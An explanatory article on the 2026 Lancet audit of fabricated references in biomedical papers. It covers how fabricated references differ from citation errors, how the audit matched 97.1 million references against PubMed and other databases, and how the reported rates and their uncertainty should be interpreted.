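# Fabricated citations in biomedical papers: the 2026 Lancet audit and how such references are counted, explained and caught

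## What a fabricated reference is and what the audit reported

A fabricated reference is an entry in a paper's reference list whose title matches no published work. It usually looks like any other entry, with authors, a year, a journal and page numbers. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce such entries when researchers use them to search for literature or tidy up a bibliography, and some of those entries are published.

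In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a count of fabricated references in biomedical papers. Maxim Topaz, who works on AI in health care at Columbia University's School of Nursing and its Data Science Institute, led the work with Nir Roguin, Pallavi Gupta, Zhihong Zhang and Laura-Maria Peltonen. The team checked 97.1 million of the references in about 2.5 million papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

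Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, gives a different total, 4,406, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Two digits are swapped by mistake. The university gives the total as 4,046, as do the news service HealthDay (2026) and CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

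The 4,046 fabricated references are a small share of those checked. The published totals work out to about one fabricated reference in 24,000 and about one affected paper in 880. Those averages cover the whole period, and the rate was higher in the first seven weeks of 2026, when one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference. Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two, and 246 had three or more. Topaz often uses as an example a 2025 article in an open-access cancer journal about ways of joining the ureters to the bowel. Of the 30 references that the team could check in it, 18 were fabricated. CIDRAP reports that each of these suited the article's narrow surgical topic and carried the names of real urologists.

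The audit appeared as a research letter, a short article that was peer reviewed and ran to three pages. Topaz and colleagues collected new data, so CIDRAP is wrong to call the audit a systematic review, which gathers and weighs the existing studies on a question.

### How the audit began

Topaz started the project after an editor caught a false reference in one of his own manuscripts, as he told 林 (2026) in the Chinese-language interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机*. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary that he meant to send to a journal. Since he does research on AI, he knew that these tools make things up, so he checked the citations. The manuscript went through several rounds of revision and self-checking. The journal's editor then queried one of the references, which turned out to be a nonexistent work that the chatbot had added.

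He said it struck him that if someone who works with these systems every day could miss a fabricated reference, ordinary researchers would too. He also said that nobody had yet measured how often such references get through peer review and into print. That may well have been true when he began, but others were counting by the time the letter came out. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature published in *Nature* a month before the letter, describes two counts from computer-science conferences and adds one of its own.

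### References, PubMed and identifiers

References support a paper's assertions, direct readers to earlier work and credit the people who did it, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). Citation counts are also used to calculate the impact factor, which ranks journals, and the h-index, which ranks researchers. In medicine, a reference is often the only support given for a claim about how well a treatment works, because the author is relying on a trial that someone else ran.

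Publishers and libraries attach identifiers to a cited work to help readers find it. The audit involves two databases with similar names. PubMed, a free catalogue run by the US National Library of Medicine, holds more than 37 million records of biomedical books and articles, with abstracts but without the full texts. Each record has a number, the PubMed identifier or PMID. PubMed Central is a separate archive of full texts with its own identifiers, called PMCIDs. Because people mix the two up, Texas Wesleyan University has a guide comparing them. PubMed Central opened in 2000 and held 11.3 million articles in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the National Library of Medicine's *About PMC*. It stores them as XML, a marked-up text format that lets a program extract each reference separately.

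Topaz and colleagues searched the PubMed Central Open Access Subset, which contains articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licences, as the National Library of Medicine's *PMC Open Access Subset* explains. Articles that are free to read in the archive are not necessarily free to reuse, and the library permits bulk copying only for certain parts of it, including this subset. The phrase "PubMed-indexed papers" in Retraction Watch's headline is therefore too broad, because a paywalled paper can have a PubMed record and still lie outside the audit.

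The team also required each reference to have a PMID. HealthDay reports that 2,471,758 papers contained 125,615,773 structured references, and that the researchers excluded the 23% without a PMID, leaving 97.1 million.

The other common identifier is the DOI, a permanent code for an article, book or preprint. Publishers register their works and DOIs with agencies such as Crossref, and clicking a DOI in a reference list should take the reader to the work. Crossref issues each publisher a prefix, which begins the DOI, and the publisher makes up the rest. An author or a piece of software can type a code that starts with a real prefix and ends with invented characters.

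### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Topaz and colleagues define fabricated references as "references whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication". Two other faults in references are far older and need different checks.

A *reference error* is a wrong detail in an entry for a real work. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference on computing education, gives a typical example in which a reference list names only four of a brain-imaging study's six authors. Readers can still find the study easily.

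An *unsupported citation* points to a real work that does not back up the claim, though every detail of the reference may be correct. Baethge and Jergas take their examples from a 1985 study by De Lacey and co-workers. One paper stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. In a milder case, a paper reported "42 patients" where the original had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Researchers in this field call wrong reference details "citation errors" and misreported content "quotation errors", even when no words are quoted.

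A database search can show that a cited title does not exist, and comparing the entry with the database record can reveal a wrong year or a missing author. A person or program has to read a source to discover that it does not support a claim. The Lancet audit counted only fabricated references.

Actual references don't always fit these categories neatly. Denny and colleagues searched computing-education papers for references with demonstrably false content and found 30. Thirteen seemed to be entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false author names, and in some cases a false venue or year. One gives the correct title, conference and DOI of a 2023 paper on AI code generation but credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent researchers who had nothing to do with it. Denny and colleagues count this as a hallucinated reference, the usual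 term for one that a language model made up. The Lancet definition depends on the title, so it would class this as a reference error and reduce their count from 30 to 13.

Other researchers have defined fabrication differently. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write literature reviews and then tried to trace every reference. They accepted a reference as real if its title and authors both closely matched those of a publication, so a real title under three wrong names would probably not qualify. They treated a wrong volume, page range or DOI as an error rather than a fabrication. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, also counted small slips in titles and names as errors, such as one author's initials ending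 up on the next author in the list. None of these rules is wrong, but because they differ, percentages from different studies cannot be compared directly.

Authors shorten the titles of papers they cite, and Naddaf and Quill note that a language model may reword titles when asked only to format a list. Anyone counting fabricated references must therefore decide how inaccurate a title can be before it counts as invented. Topaz told 林 that the hardest technical problem in the audit was avoiding false alarms, particularly in distinguishing fabrications from careless errors and harmless habits such as abbreviating titles.

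One borderline case involved Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse. Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, which was odd because he studies how to spot fabricated papers. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the entry named *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac could see what had probably happened because the work was his own, but a program searching for that title in *Nature* would have found nothing. Brett Duane, who co-wrote the dental paper, told Naddaf and Quill that it was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", and the journal later corrected the entry to cite the preprint.

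Sometimes the database is wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the record in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the printed paper but wrong in the library's data. Accented letters often caused the errors. For example, the library had recorded the name Chesñevar as "Ches nevar". So a failed search shows only that a reference is *unmatched*. The reference may be invented, it may be badly recorded, or it may cite a real work that the database does not hold, such as an article in a regional journal in another language.

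### One invented reference, field by field

Naddaf and Quill reproduce a reference that an AI system generated during a 2025 study. The cited article does not exist, but almost every part of the reference has some basis in fact.

| Field | What the entry gives | Why it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenage mental health; Abel and Weisz have both written papers with Schleider |
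| Year | 2022 | It fits the volume number |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | Real papers by these authors have some of the same words in their titles |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | The journal exists, and the title is the kind a review journal prints |
| Volume and pages | 18, 351–378 | Volume 18 is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for the volume |
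| DOI | A code that begins 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy | The journal's real DOIs begin in the same way |

Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, calls entries like this "Frankenstein" citations, after the monster stitched together from parts. Knowing the field offers little protection, because familiar names make the entry convincing. A psychologist who works on brief therapies would recognise the names, remember that the three have collaborated, and very likely read on.

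Only a lookup reveals that no publication has the entry's title and that its DOI leads nowhere. Checking only that a DOI opens a journal page can miss a fabricated reference, though. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o supplied for invented references in an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

### What "fabricated" leaves open

In research ethics, fabrication normally means making up data or results, and it is a charge of misconduct. The audit uses the word more loosely, for any reference to a work that does not exist, however the reference arose. Topaz and colleagues name three possible origins: deliberate misconduct, uncritical use of AI writing tools, and paper mills, which are businesses that produce fraudulent papers or sell authorship on them. The false reference in Topaz's own commentary would have counted as fabricated, although he had tried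 to check the reference list.

Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the fabricated references in papers with only one or two "are likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". This is his interpretation, since a reference list doesn't show what its author knew. Other cases look less innocent. CIDRAP describes 11 papers published in a single surgical journal in 2025 with the same two core authors. Together, the papers had 15 fabricated references, on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria. The team considered this consistent with a paper mill. The total of 2,810 includes both kinds of paper, and the published figures do not separate them.

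Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the open-access publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and judging intent is up to institutions.

The popular alternative, "hallucinated", has the opposite drawback of naming a cause. It suits an experiment in which researchers watched a language model produce the reference. When a reference appears in a printed paper, readers can usually only infer the cause, though the inference is often a good one.

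### Errors before language models

References in medical papers often contained errors long before ChatGPT. *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2021), a Cochrane review whose literature searches stop in 2007, collected 66 surveys of reference accuracy. The median survey found wrong details in 38% of references, and the median rate of misreported content was 20%. *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS* (Mohta, 2008) found errors in 29 of the 106 references it could check from one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery. The most common error was a wrong author name.

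For unsupported citations, the best current figure comes from Baethge and Jergas, who pooled 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations that authors had made between 1984 and 2022. They found that 16.9% misreported the source and 8.0% did so seriously. The rate had not changed in four decades. Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had reported 25.4%, but the difference is mostly due to a change of method. Many older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of times authors had cited them, which is larger because authors often cite one reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the studies in their 2015 paper using the number of times cited, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had made a similar adjustment and reached 14.5%.

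In the Lancet letter, Topaz and colleagues write that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, and conclude that peer reviewers do not routinely verify references. The figure looks very much like the 25.4% from 2015. If that is where it comes from, it measures how often cited sources fail to support the claim, not how often entries are faulty or missing, and the newer estimate of that rate is nearer one in six. The conclusion holds either way, since reviewers who routinely checked references would have caught many of these errors.

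If 8% of quotations seriously misrepresent a real source, as in the old figures, and one checked reference in 24,000 is fabricated, then serious misrepresentation is roughly two thousand times as common as fabrication. The comparison is crude, because one rate is per quotation and the other is per reference, but it gives some support to an objection from Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University. He called the audit "simplistic" when Retraction Watch asked him about it, and said that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete without being wholly invented.

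Topaz considers fabricated references different in kind from older citation errors. In the older errors, he told 林, a page number was wrong or an author had misread a finding, but the cited article existed. A reader who doubted the claim could check it against the article, whereas a claim that rests on a fabricated reference has no source at all. Fabricated references are also much easier to count because the cited articles don't exist. A program can establish that a title is missing from the databases without analyzing the text of the paper that cites it.

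## How the audit checked 97 million references

The audit depends on PMIDs. A program can fetch the PubMed record for a reference's PMID and check whether it describes the cited work. If it doesn't, either the PMID is wrong or the work does not exist, and a search for the title should show which. The audit, which Columbia Nursing calls "AI-assisted", used a language model for one filter and mostly database lookups and text comparison for the rest.

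Two references help show what each step does. The first is the invented article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session interventions. Suppose an author had copied it into a paper that PubMed Central archives. The second, an example from Research Information's *The fake citation landscape*, is to a real article but contains a mistake. Kramer and Boelk's study of what leads to conflict in families with a dying relative in hospice care appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*, but a paper in a Sage journal cites it as an article in a social-work journal, volume 11, pages 5 to 22.

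### From 125.6 million references to 97.1 million

The team first extracted the references from the full-text XML files, in which tags mark the parts of each reference. The National Library of Medicine's guide *Two Citation Styles* uses a 2005 study by Petitti and co-workers as its example. One tag encloses the title, "Blood pressure levels before dementia", and others enclose the journal, year, volume and first page, so a program can identify where the title ends. The team extracted about 51 references per paper.

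Not all publishers tag their references this carefully. The guide recommends tagging as many parts as possible but does not enforce it. A publisher can supply a whole reference as one untagged string, which leaves a program no separate title to compare. Some editors also put a note such as "[Retracted]" inside the title, which the guide advises against. Faults like these can make a good reference look wrong later. Both example references are in a standard format and should come through extraction intact.

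The next step removed far more references, about 28.5 million (23%), because the team kept only those with a PMID. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the remaining 97.1 million as having a DOI or a PMID, but HealthDay and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) both say that a PMID was required. The confusion may have arisen because the team also used Crossref, which registers DOIs, to check the references it kept. News reports call the 97.1 million references "verified", meaning that the team could check them, not that they were all correct.

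Requiring a PMID means far fewer real references can be wrongly counted as fabricated, because it excludes most books, websites and official reports, the works a database search is most likely to miss. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that automated checks cover such sources incompletely, and that a failed search should lead to a manual review, not be taken as proof of fabrication.

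The same requirement also excludes many of the references the audit was meant to find. An article that nobody wrote has no PubMed record, so the Schleider entry would normally have no PMID and would be excluded without being checked. Kramer and Boelk's article is real, so its entry could easily have a PMID.

However, all 4,046 references on the final list had PMIDs. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, a later paper by the team (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes them as nonexistent titles paired with "identifiers that resolve to unrelated papers". The rest of the Schleider example therefore assumes that the entry has also acquired another paper's PMID.

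### Comparing each reference with its record

For each reference, the team fetched the PubMed and Crossref records and scored how closely their text matched the details in the citing paper, according to CIDRAP. A low score flagged the reference for further checks.

The later paper describes one way to calculate such a score. Topaz and colleagues tested how well 26 language models supply missing references, and looked up every title the models produced. They removed differences in capital letters and punctuation, then compared titles with a standard Python function. The function finds the stretches of text that two titles share, doubles the number of characters in them, and divides by the combined length of both titles, so identical titles score 1. The team treated 0.90 or more as a possible match. The Lancet audit may have used a different formula or threshold.

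When a title is short, one missing word can put a real article below the 0.90 threshold. "Blood pressure levels before dementia" has 37 characters including spaces. If an author leaves out "levels", 30 remain, and all 30 appear in the full title. The score is 2 × 30 ÷ (37 + 30), or 0.896, just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold would let this reference pass, but it would also let through more invented titles that resemble real ones.

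The title in the Schleider entry would probably have little in common with the title in the PubMed record, so the program would flag it. The program could miss the entry if the PMID happened to belong to a similar article, perhaps another review of single-session interventions. The audit could realistically miss fabrications this way, because language models build titles from phrases common in the field.

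Whether the program flags the Kramer and Boelk entry depends on its PMID. If the PMID is correct, the titles match and the entry probably passes despite naming the wrong journal. If someone looked up the social-work journal and attached the PMID of whatever article starts on page 5, the titles don't match and the program flags a real reference.

### Separating false alarms from fabrications

Topaz found false alarms hard to avoid because the audit checked so many references. If the comparison wrongly flagged only one correct reference in 10,000, it would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references the audit reported.

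The team therefore put the flagged references through a series of filters. Some mismatches come from faults in the file rather than from the author. For example, an untagged string or a misplaced tag can make the program compare a title with a journal name. Filters for these parsing faults can remove such mismatches without checking whether the cited work exists, but they can also discard an invented reference that is badly tagged. Neither example reference has such a fault, so both would go on to the next filter.

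The team used a language model at this stage. Retraction Watch reports that its purpose was to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, including informally shortened titles. A model can identify "Blood pressure before dementia" as very likely the Petitti study, which a character count cannot do. But if the model wrongly treats an invented title as a loose version of the title in the record, the reference drops out of the count and nobody looks at it again. The Schleider entry should stay flagged unless its borrowed PMID leads to a paper on a similar subject. Kramer and Boelk's should also stay flagged if it has the wrong PMID, because the title in that record belongs to a different article and no abbreviation explains the difference.

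The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of research from all fields, and Google Scholar is a broad search engine for academic writing. Searching beyond PubMed reduces the risk of labelling a real work as fabricated. In the later study of language models, OpenAlex turned up 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature, and the researchers might have mistaken many of them for fabrications if they had searched only PubMed.

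Kramer and Boelk's article turns up in this search, so the audit would class their entry as a reference error (a real work linked to the wrong identifier) and leave it out of the 4,046. The Schleider title turns up nowhere, so the audit would class that entry as fabricated.

A real article will look fabricated in the search if the reference to it has the wrong PMID and a heavily reworded title, or if none of the four databases holds the article. An invented article can also look real, because Google Scholar creates some entries from other papers' reference lists. A fabricated reference that several authors have copied may therefore appear there as a publication.

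### What the 91% means

The team tested its system on 500 records. Topaz told 林 that independent human reviewers checked the results and that the system's precision was 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. If that figure applies to the final list of 4,046 references, about 360 are false alarms and around 3,680 are fabricated. That is fewer than four false alarms for every million references checked.

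The 91% is an estimate. If the 500 records were a random sample of the final list, the 95% confidence interval for the precision is roughly 88% to 93%, which means between about 275 and 480 false alarms. Even at the low end, thousands of published references cannot be traced to a real paper. If false alarms occurred at a steady rate, they would also tend to make the rise since 2023 look smaller than it was, because they would make up a larger share of the low early counts.

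A test of flagged references cannot show how many fabrications the audit missed. To measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that a check finds, the reviewers would also have had to look for fabrications among the references the system passed. Practical Neurology lists the lack of a recall estimate among the audit's limitations.

Estimating how many fabricated references the audit missed is much harder because fabrications are so rare. If it missed as many among the 97.1 million as it found, a reviewer would have to check about 24,000 randomly chosen references that had passed to expect to find one, and a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain none. An easier method would be to plant several hundred invented references in a set of papers, each with another article's PMID, and count how many the system caught. This would test the comparison, the filters and the title search.

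Planted references of that kind would still not show how many of the 28.5 million references without a PMID are fabricated. If fabrications were as common there as among the references the team checked, the audit would have missed about 1,200 more. Fabrications are probably much more common there, since a reference to a nonexistent article normally has no PMID. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 28,500 fabricated references, seven times the audit's total. Nobody can derive the real rate from the audit, but its total is best read as a minimum. A Cornell-led audit avoids the problem by searching for titles directly, and its count is many times higher.

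### How a reference to nothing gets a PMID

A commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggested that software at the publishers or at PubMed Central had attached the PMIDs by loose matching, but gave no evidence. Documentation from the software's makers and the National Library of Medicine does show that such matching takes place and how it could go wrong.

An author's reference list usually reaches the publisher as text. During production, the publisher converts it to tagged XML, which has an optional slot for each reference's identifier, as NLM's *Publication Identifier for a Cited Publication* shows. Publishers want identifiers because they become clickable links, and software can add them automatically.

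One such program is eXtyles, made by the company Inera. According to Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction*, it sends every journal reference to PubMed's batch citation checker, which looks for a matching record. When PubMed covers the journal but finds no match, the software warns the editor that the first author's name, the volume, the year or the first page may be wrong, but the warning doesn't mention the article's title. According to the library's tagging guide, the title is among the useful details, but citation matchers put more emphasis on the first page than on the last.

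This approach makes sense for real references, because authors often shorten or misspell titles, while a journal, volume and first page usually identify a single article. It works badly when an invented reference happens to have the same numbers as a real one. For example, if a real article begins on page 351 of volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, the Schleider entry would match that article's record on journal, year, volume and first page, and differ only in authors and title.

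Inera also makes Edifix, which finds PMIDs by what the company calls "fuzzy matching." Some details can be missing or wrong as long as most of the others exactly match the PubMed record. For journal references, Edifix is more lenient about mismatched titles and authors, so the Schleider entry, with the right numbers and the wrong names, could plausibly pass.

eXtyles has a safeguard against this. When the title in PubMed differs greatly from the author's, the software leaves the reference as it is and inserts a comment for the editor. An editor who reads the comment has a good chance of spotting an invented reference. An editor with hundreds of references to get through may take it for one more sloppy title.

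According to Inera, the software's correction mode fills in missing details from PubMed and corrects mismatches. If an invented reference is close enough to a real article, the software could replace the invented details and turn it into a correct reference to a paper the author never saw. The audit would then find nothing wrong, even though the paper might not support the claim it is cited for.

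PubMed Central also does its own matching. Maloney, Sequeira and colleagues (2013), in *PubMed Central*, describe software that searches the archive's articles every day for references to other papers in PubMed and PubMed Central. It rechecks each article about every two months, because a cited paper may have entered the databases in the meantime. It also confirms that each item it finds exists in the database, though a link can still lead to the wrong article.

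Under that system, the archive kept its links in a separate database and added them when a reader opened the page. It sent any errors back to publishers rather than correcting their files. If the archive still worked this way when Topaz's team extracted the references, most of the PMIDs in the XML would have come from publishers. But NCBI, the part of the library that publishes this description, marks it as a historical reference that may be out of date (NCBI, 2013).

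A PMID can also come from the language model that wrote the reference. PMIDs are plain numbers assigned roughly in order, so an invented number of the right length will often belong to a real paper on another subject. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told Nature that AI also invents DOIs, for genuine references as well as fabricated ones.

Experiments show how often models get PMIDs wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that the chatbot gave for orthopaedic recommendations. About 7% were fabricated, but 37% had a wrong PMID, which was the most common error. In the later study by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PMID of an orthodontics paper. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI systems on open biomedical questions, found that only about 0.7% of the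 identifiers in 4,863 citations did not exist. That figure may not apply to chatbots in general, because systems that can look papers up may do better than a chatbot writing from memory.

If an author pastes in a chatbot's reference list with PMIDs, the publisher may copy the numbers into the XML. This fits the team's statement that the identifiers led to unrelated papers, though loose matching could have the same result. To help tell the two explanations apart, Topaz's team could compare the journal named in each of the 4,046 references with the journal in the PubMed record. Matching software would usually pick an article from the named journal, often one with the same volume and first page, while a number invented by a language model could lead to any journal in PubMed.

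The answer would matter for any comparison between publishers. If loose matching supplied most of the PMIDs, a publisher whose software matches loosely would have more of its fabricated references caught, and one that adds few PMIDs would appear to have fewer than it does. According to Retraction Watch, the team's interactive website, CITADEL, shows that one unnamed publisher had more than fourteen times the fabrication rate of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to give rates for named publishers because raw figures would mislead unless adjusted for the number and type of papers each publisher has in PubMed. They would also need adjusting for how each publisher adds PMIDs.

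### Flemyng's objection

Ella Flemyng is head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. She told Retraction Watch that the findings were "serious" but that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". She acknowledged that the team had validated its approach on 500 records and discussed the main limitations. But in her view, confidence in an AI-assisted audit depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated the system, how it handled errors, and whether others can reproduce the work.

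She has a point, because small choices can change the total considerably. The similarity threshold determines which references the program flags, and the model's instructions determine which of those it accepts as abbreviations. The meaning of the 91% also depends on how the team chose its 500 records. It supports the estimate of 360 false alarms if they were a random sample of the final list, but it is much weaker evidence if they came from an earlier stage. The letter is only three pages long, so it has little room for these details.

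Her objection weakens the basic finding less. Anyone can check a suspect reference by searching for its title, and the papers are free to download in bulk, so another team could build its own system and run it on the same files. That team might count 3,500 or 5,000 fabricated references instead of 4,046, but even if hundreds were false alarms, thousands of references to nonexistent articles would remain.

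Topaz has since said a little more about the method, telling 林 in June about the layers of checks, the language-model screening and the independent reviewers. The later paper, from September 2026, describes its own procedure much more fully. Topaz and colleagues give the similarity formula and the threshold, and promise to deposit the scoring script in a public repository. They used no language model to classify the references and reviewed every possible title match by hand. These details belong to a different study, so they do not answer Flemyng's questions about the Lancet audit, but they show that the group can document this kind of work in detail. The paper also calls the references that the audit flagged "suspected fabrications", which is more cautious than the wording in the university's release.

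The September study used 50 of the fabricated references from published papers. It does not release the passages that contained them, saying that this could identify the papers. This protects authors who made an honest mistake, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether those references are fabricated.

One person could check the audit's entire final list in roughly two months of full-time work, since 4,046 title searches at five minutes each would take about 340 hours. This would replace the estimate of 360 false alarms with an actual count, but it would not find fabrications that the audit missed.

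## How large the rise was, by each way of counting

News reports of the audit mix two rates, which this section calls the reference rate and the paper rate. The reference rate is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and the paper rate is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. A paper with 18 fabricated references counts 18 times in the reference rate but only once in the paper rate.

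The twelvefold rise is in the reference rate, which HealthDay gives as about 4 in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch opens with the twelvefold rise but then gives the paper rate, which went from one paper in 2,828 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Those are increases of about sixfold and tenfold, so a reader who compares them with the twelvefold figure may well suspect a mistake. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports the two rates separately.

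The multiples in this table come from dividing each published rate by the one for 2023.

| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Multiple of 2023 | Papers with at least one | Multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4 | 1 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 |
| 2025, whole year | – | – | 1 in 458 | 6.2 |
| October to December 2025 | 51.3 | 12.8 | – | – |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 56.9 | 14.2 | 1 in 277 | 10.2 |

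"More than twelvefold" is correct for the reference rate at the end of 2025, but not for the paper rate over 2025 as a whole, which was about six times the 2023 level.

The 12.8-fold rise is also approximate, because the "about 4" used to calculate it is rounded. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 was affected, or 3.5 per 10,000. Each affected paper had at least one fabricated reference, so the rate of fabricated references was at least 3.5 per 10,000 papers. It was at most 4.5, because anything higher would round to 5. The rise to the last quarter of 2025 was therefore between 11.4-fold and 14.5-fold.

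### Why the two rates diverge

Most of the gap between the sixfold and twelvefold increases comes from the periods they cover. One in 458 is an average over all of 2025, when the rate was rising, while 51.3 covers only the last three months.

The missing cells can be estimated from the number of fabricated references per affected paper. That number was about 1.6 in early 2026 and 1.4 over the whole audit. If it was between 1.4 and 1.6 in 2025, the full-year reference rate was 31 to 35 per 10,000, about eight times the 2023 level.

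By the same estimate, nearly all of the rise from one paper in 458 to one in 277, which Retraction Watch calls a jump, had happened before the start of 2026. A reference rate of 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 implies that between one paper in 270 and one in 310 was already affected in that quarter.

The rest of the gap comes from affected papers having more fabricated references each. The average rose from about 1.1 in 2023 to 1.6 in early 2026, so fabricated references increased fourteenfold while affected papers increased tenfold. The 1.1 is calculated from the rounded figure of 4, so the true increase in the average could be smaller.

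A few papers with many fabricated references can noticeably raise the reference rate. The archive subset gained roughly 66,000 papers a month, so a single paper with 18 fabricated references, like the one on joining the ureters to the bowel, adds 2.7 per 10,000 to that month's reference rate, more than half the 2023 rate. One such paper barely changes the paper rate, so the paper rate is safer for judging how widespread the problem has become, though the reference rate is a better guide to how many false entries are in print.

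### Chance

Whether chance could explain the rise depends on how many affected papers are behind each rate. The audit covered 2,471,758 papers over 1,145 days, or about 788,000 a year if they were spread evenly. That figure is plausible when compared with another study's count from the same subset. *Who Funds Open Data Sharing?*, a study of data sharing in biomedicine, drew 926,299 research articles covering just under 18 months, or about 620,000 a year before adding reviews, letters and editorials.

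If 788,000 papers are published a year, the published rates imply about 280 affected papers in 2023, 1,720 in 2025 and 380 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 430 for 2024, or one paper in 1,800, which fits a rise that began partway through that year.

Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly their square root. For the 280 papers from 2023, that is about 17, which gives a 95% margin of 12% either way. The underlying rate for 2023 was therefore probably between one in 2,500 and one in 3,200. The margin for 2025 is only 5%. With both margins included, the sixfold rise could be between 5.4-fold and 7-fold, and the tenfold rise between about 9-fold and 12-fold.

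If the rate had stayed at its 2023 level, about 280 of the 2025 papers would have been affected. The actual number was about 1,720, a difference too large to be chance. These figures assume that the audited papers were spread evenly across the years, but this assumption makes little difference to the result. With half as many papers from 2023, the margin of error for that year would still be only 17%.

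The reference rate rose by 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and early 2026, from 51.3 to 56.9, but a rise this small could easily be chance. Fabricated references come in clusters, so their number varies more than it would if each occurred independently.

The flat stretch at the start is uncertain too. Columbia Nursing describes the monthly rate as stable at about 4 throughout 2023. A month at that rate has only about 26 fabricated references, so the monthly figures would vary by chance between roughly 2.5 and 5.5 even if the underlying rate were constant, which could obscure a modest increase during the year.

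### False alarms

The audit's 91% precision implies about 360 false alarms, or about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Their effect on the trend depends on when they occurred.

The false-alarm rate would have been constant if false alarms came from something unrelated to authors' behavior, such as badly tagged titles appearing at a steady rate. In that case, subtracting 1.5 from each period's rate leaves a true rate of 2.5 in 2023 and 49.8 in the last quarter of 2025, a rise of about twentyfold. False alarms would have made up more than a third of the references counted in 2023 and 3% of those counted at the end of 2025.

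If precision was constant, with 9% of flagged references wrongly flagged in every period, the rates become 3.6 and 46.7. The rise is still 12.8-fold because both rates fall by the same proportion. Precision could have stayed constant if the same habit produced both the fabrications and the false alarms. For example, an author who has a chatbot format a reference list may end up with some invented works and some real ones with reworded titles and wrong PMIDs.

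False alarms could not explain most of the rise, even if they increased faster than fabrications. They might have done so, since recent papers cite recent work, which databases may not yet include. But if all 360 false alarms fell in the last quarter of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, they would account for about 12 per 10,000 in those months, on the even spread used above. The last quarter's rate would fall from 51.3 to about 39, still nearly ten times the 2023 level. With 480 false alarms, the upper estimate, the rise would still be about ninefold.

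These limits hold only if the 91% applies to the final list. The team could settle most of the question by breaking down its 500 validated records by year. The one paper described in detail does not suggest a problem with slow databases. According to CIDRAP, its fabricated references were dated 2023 or 2024 and the paper came out in 2025, so real articles from those years would normally have been indexed by the time of the audit.

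### Changes in the archive

Changes in the archive could also have made fabrications more common or easier to find. In the letter, the team does not rule out changes in indexing practices or more activity by paper mills, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

Both of the audit's rates are per paper, so growth in publishing would raise them only if it also changed the kinds of papers published. Open-access publishing did expand. In *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*, Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026) estimate that spending on open-access fees at those publishers was 40% higher in 2025 than in 2023, after inflation.

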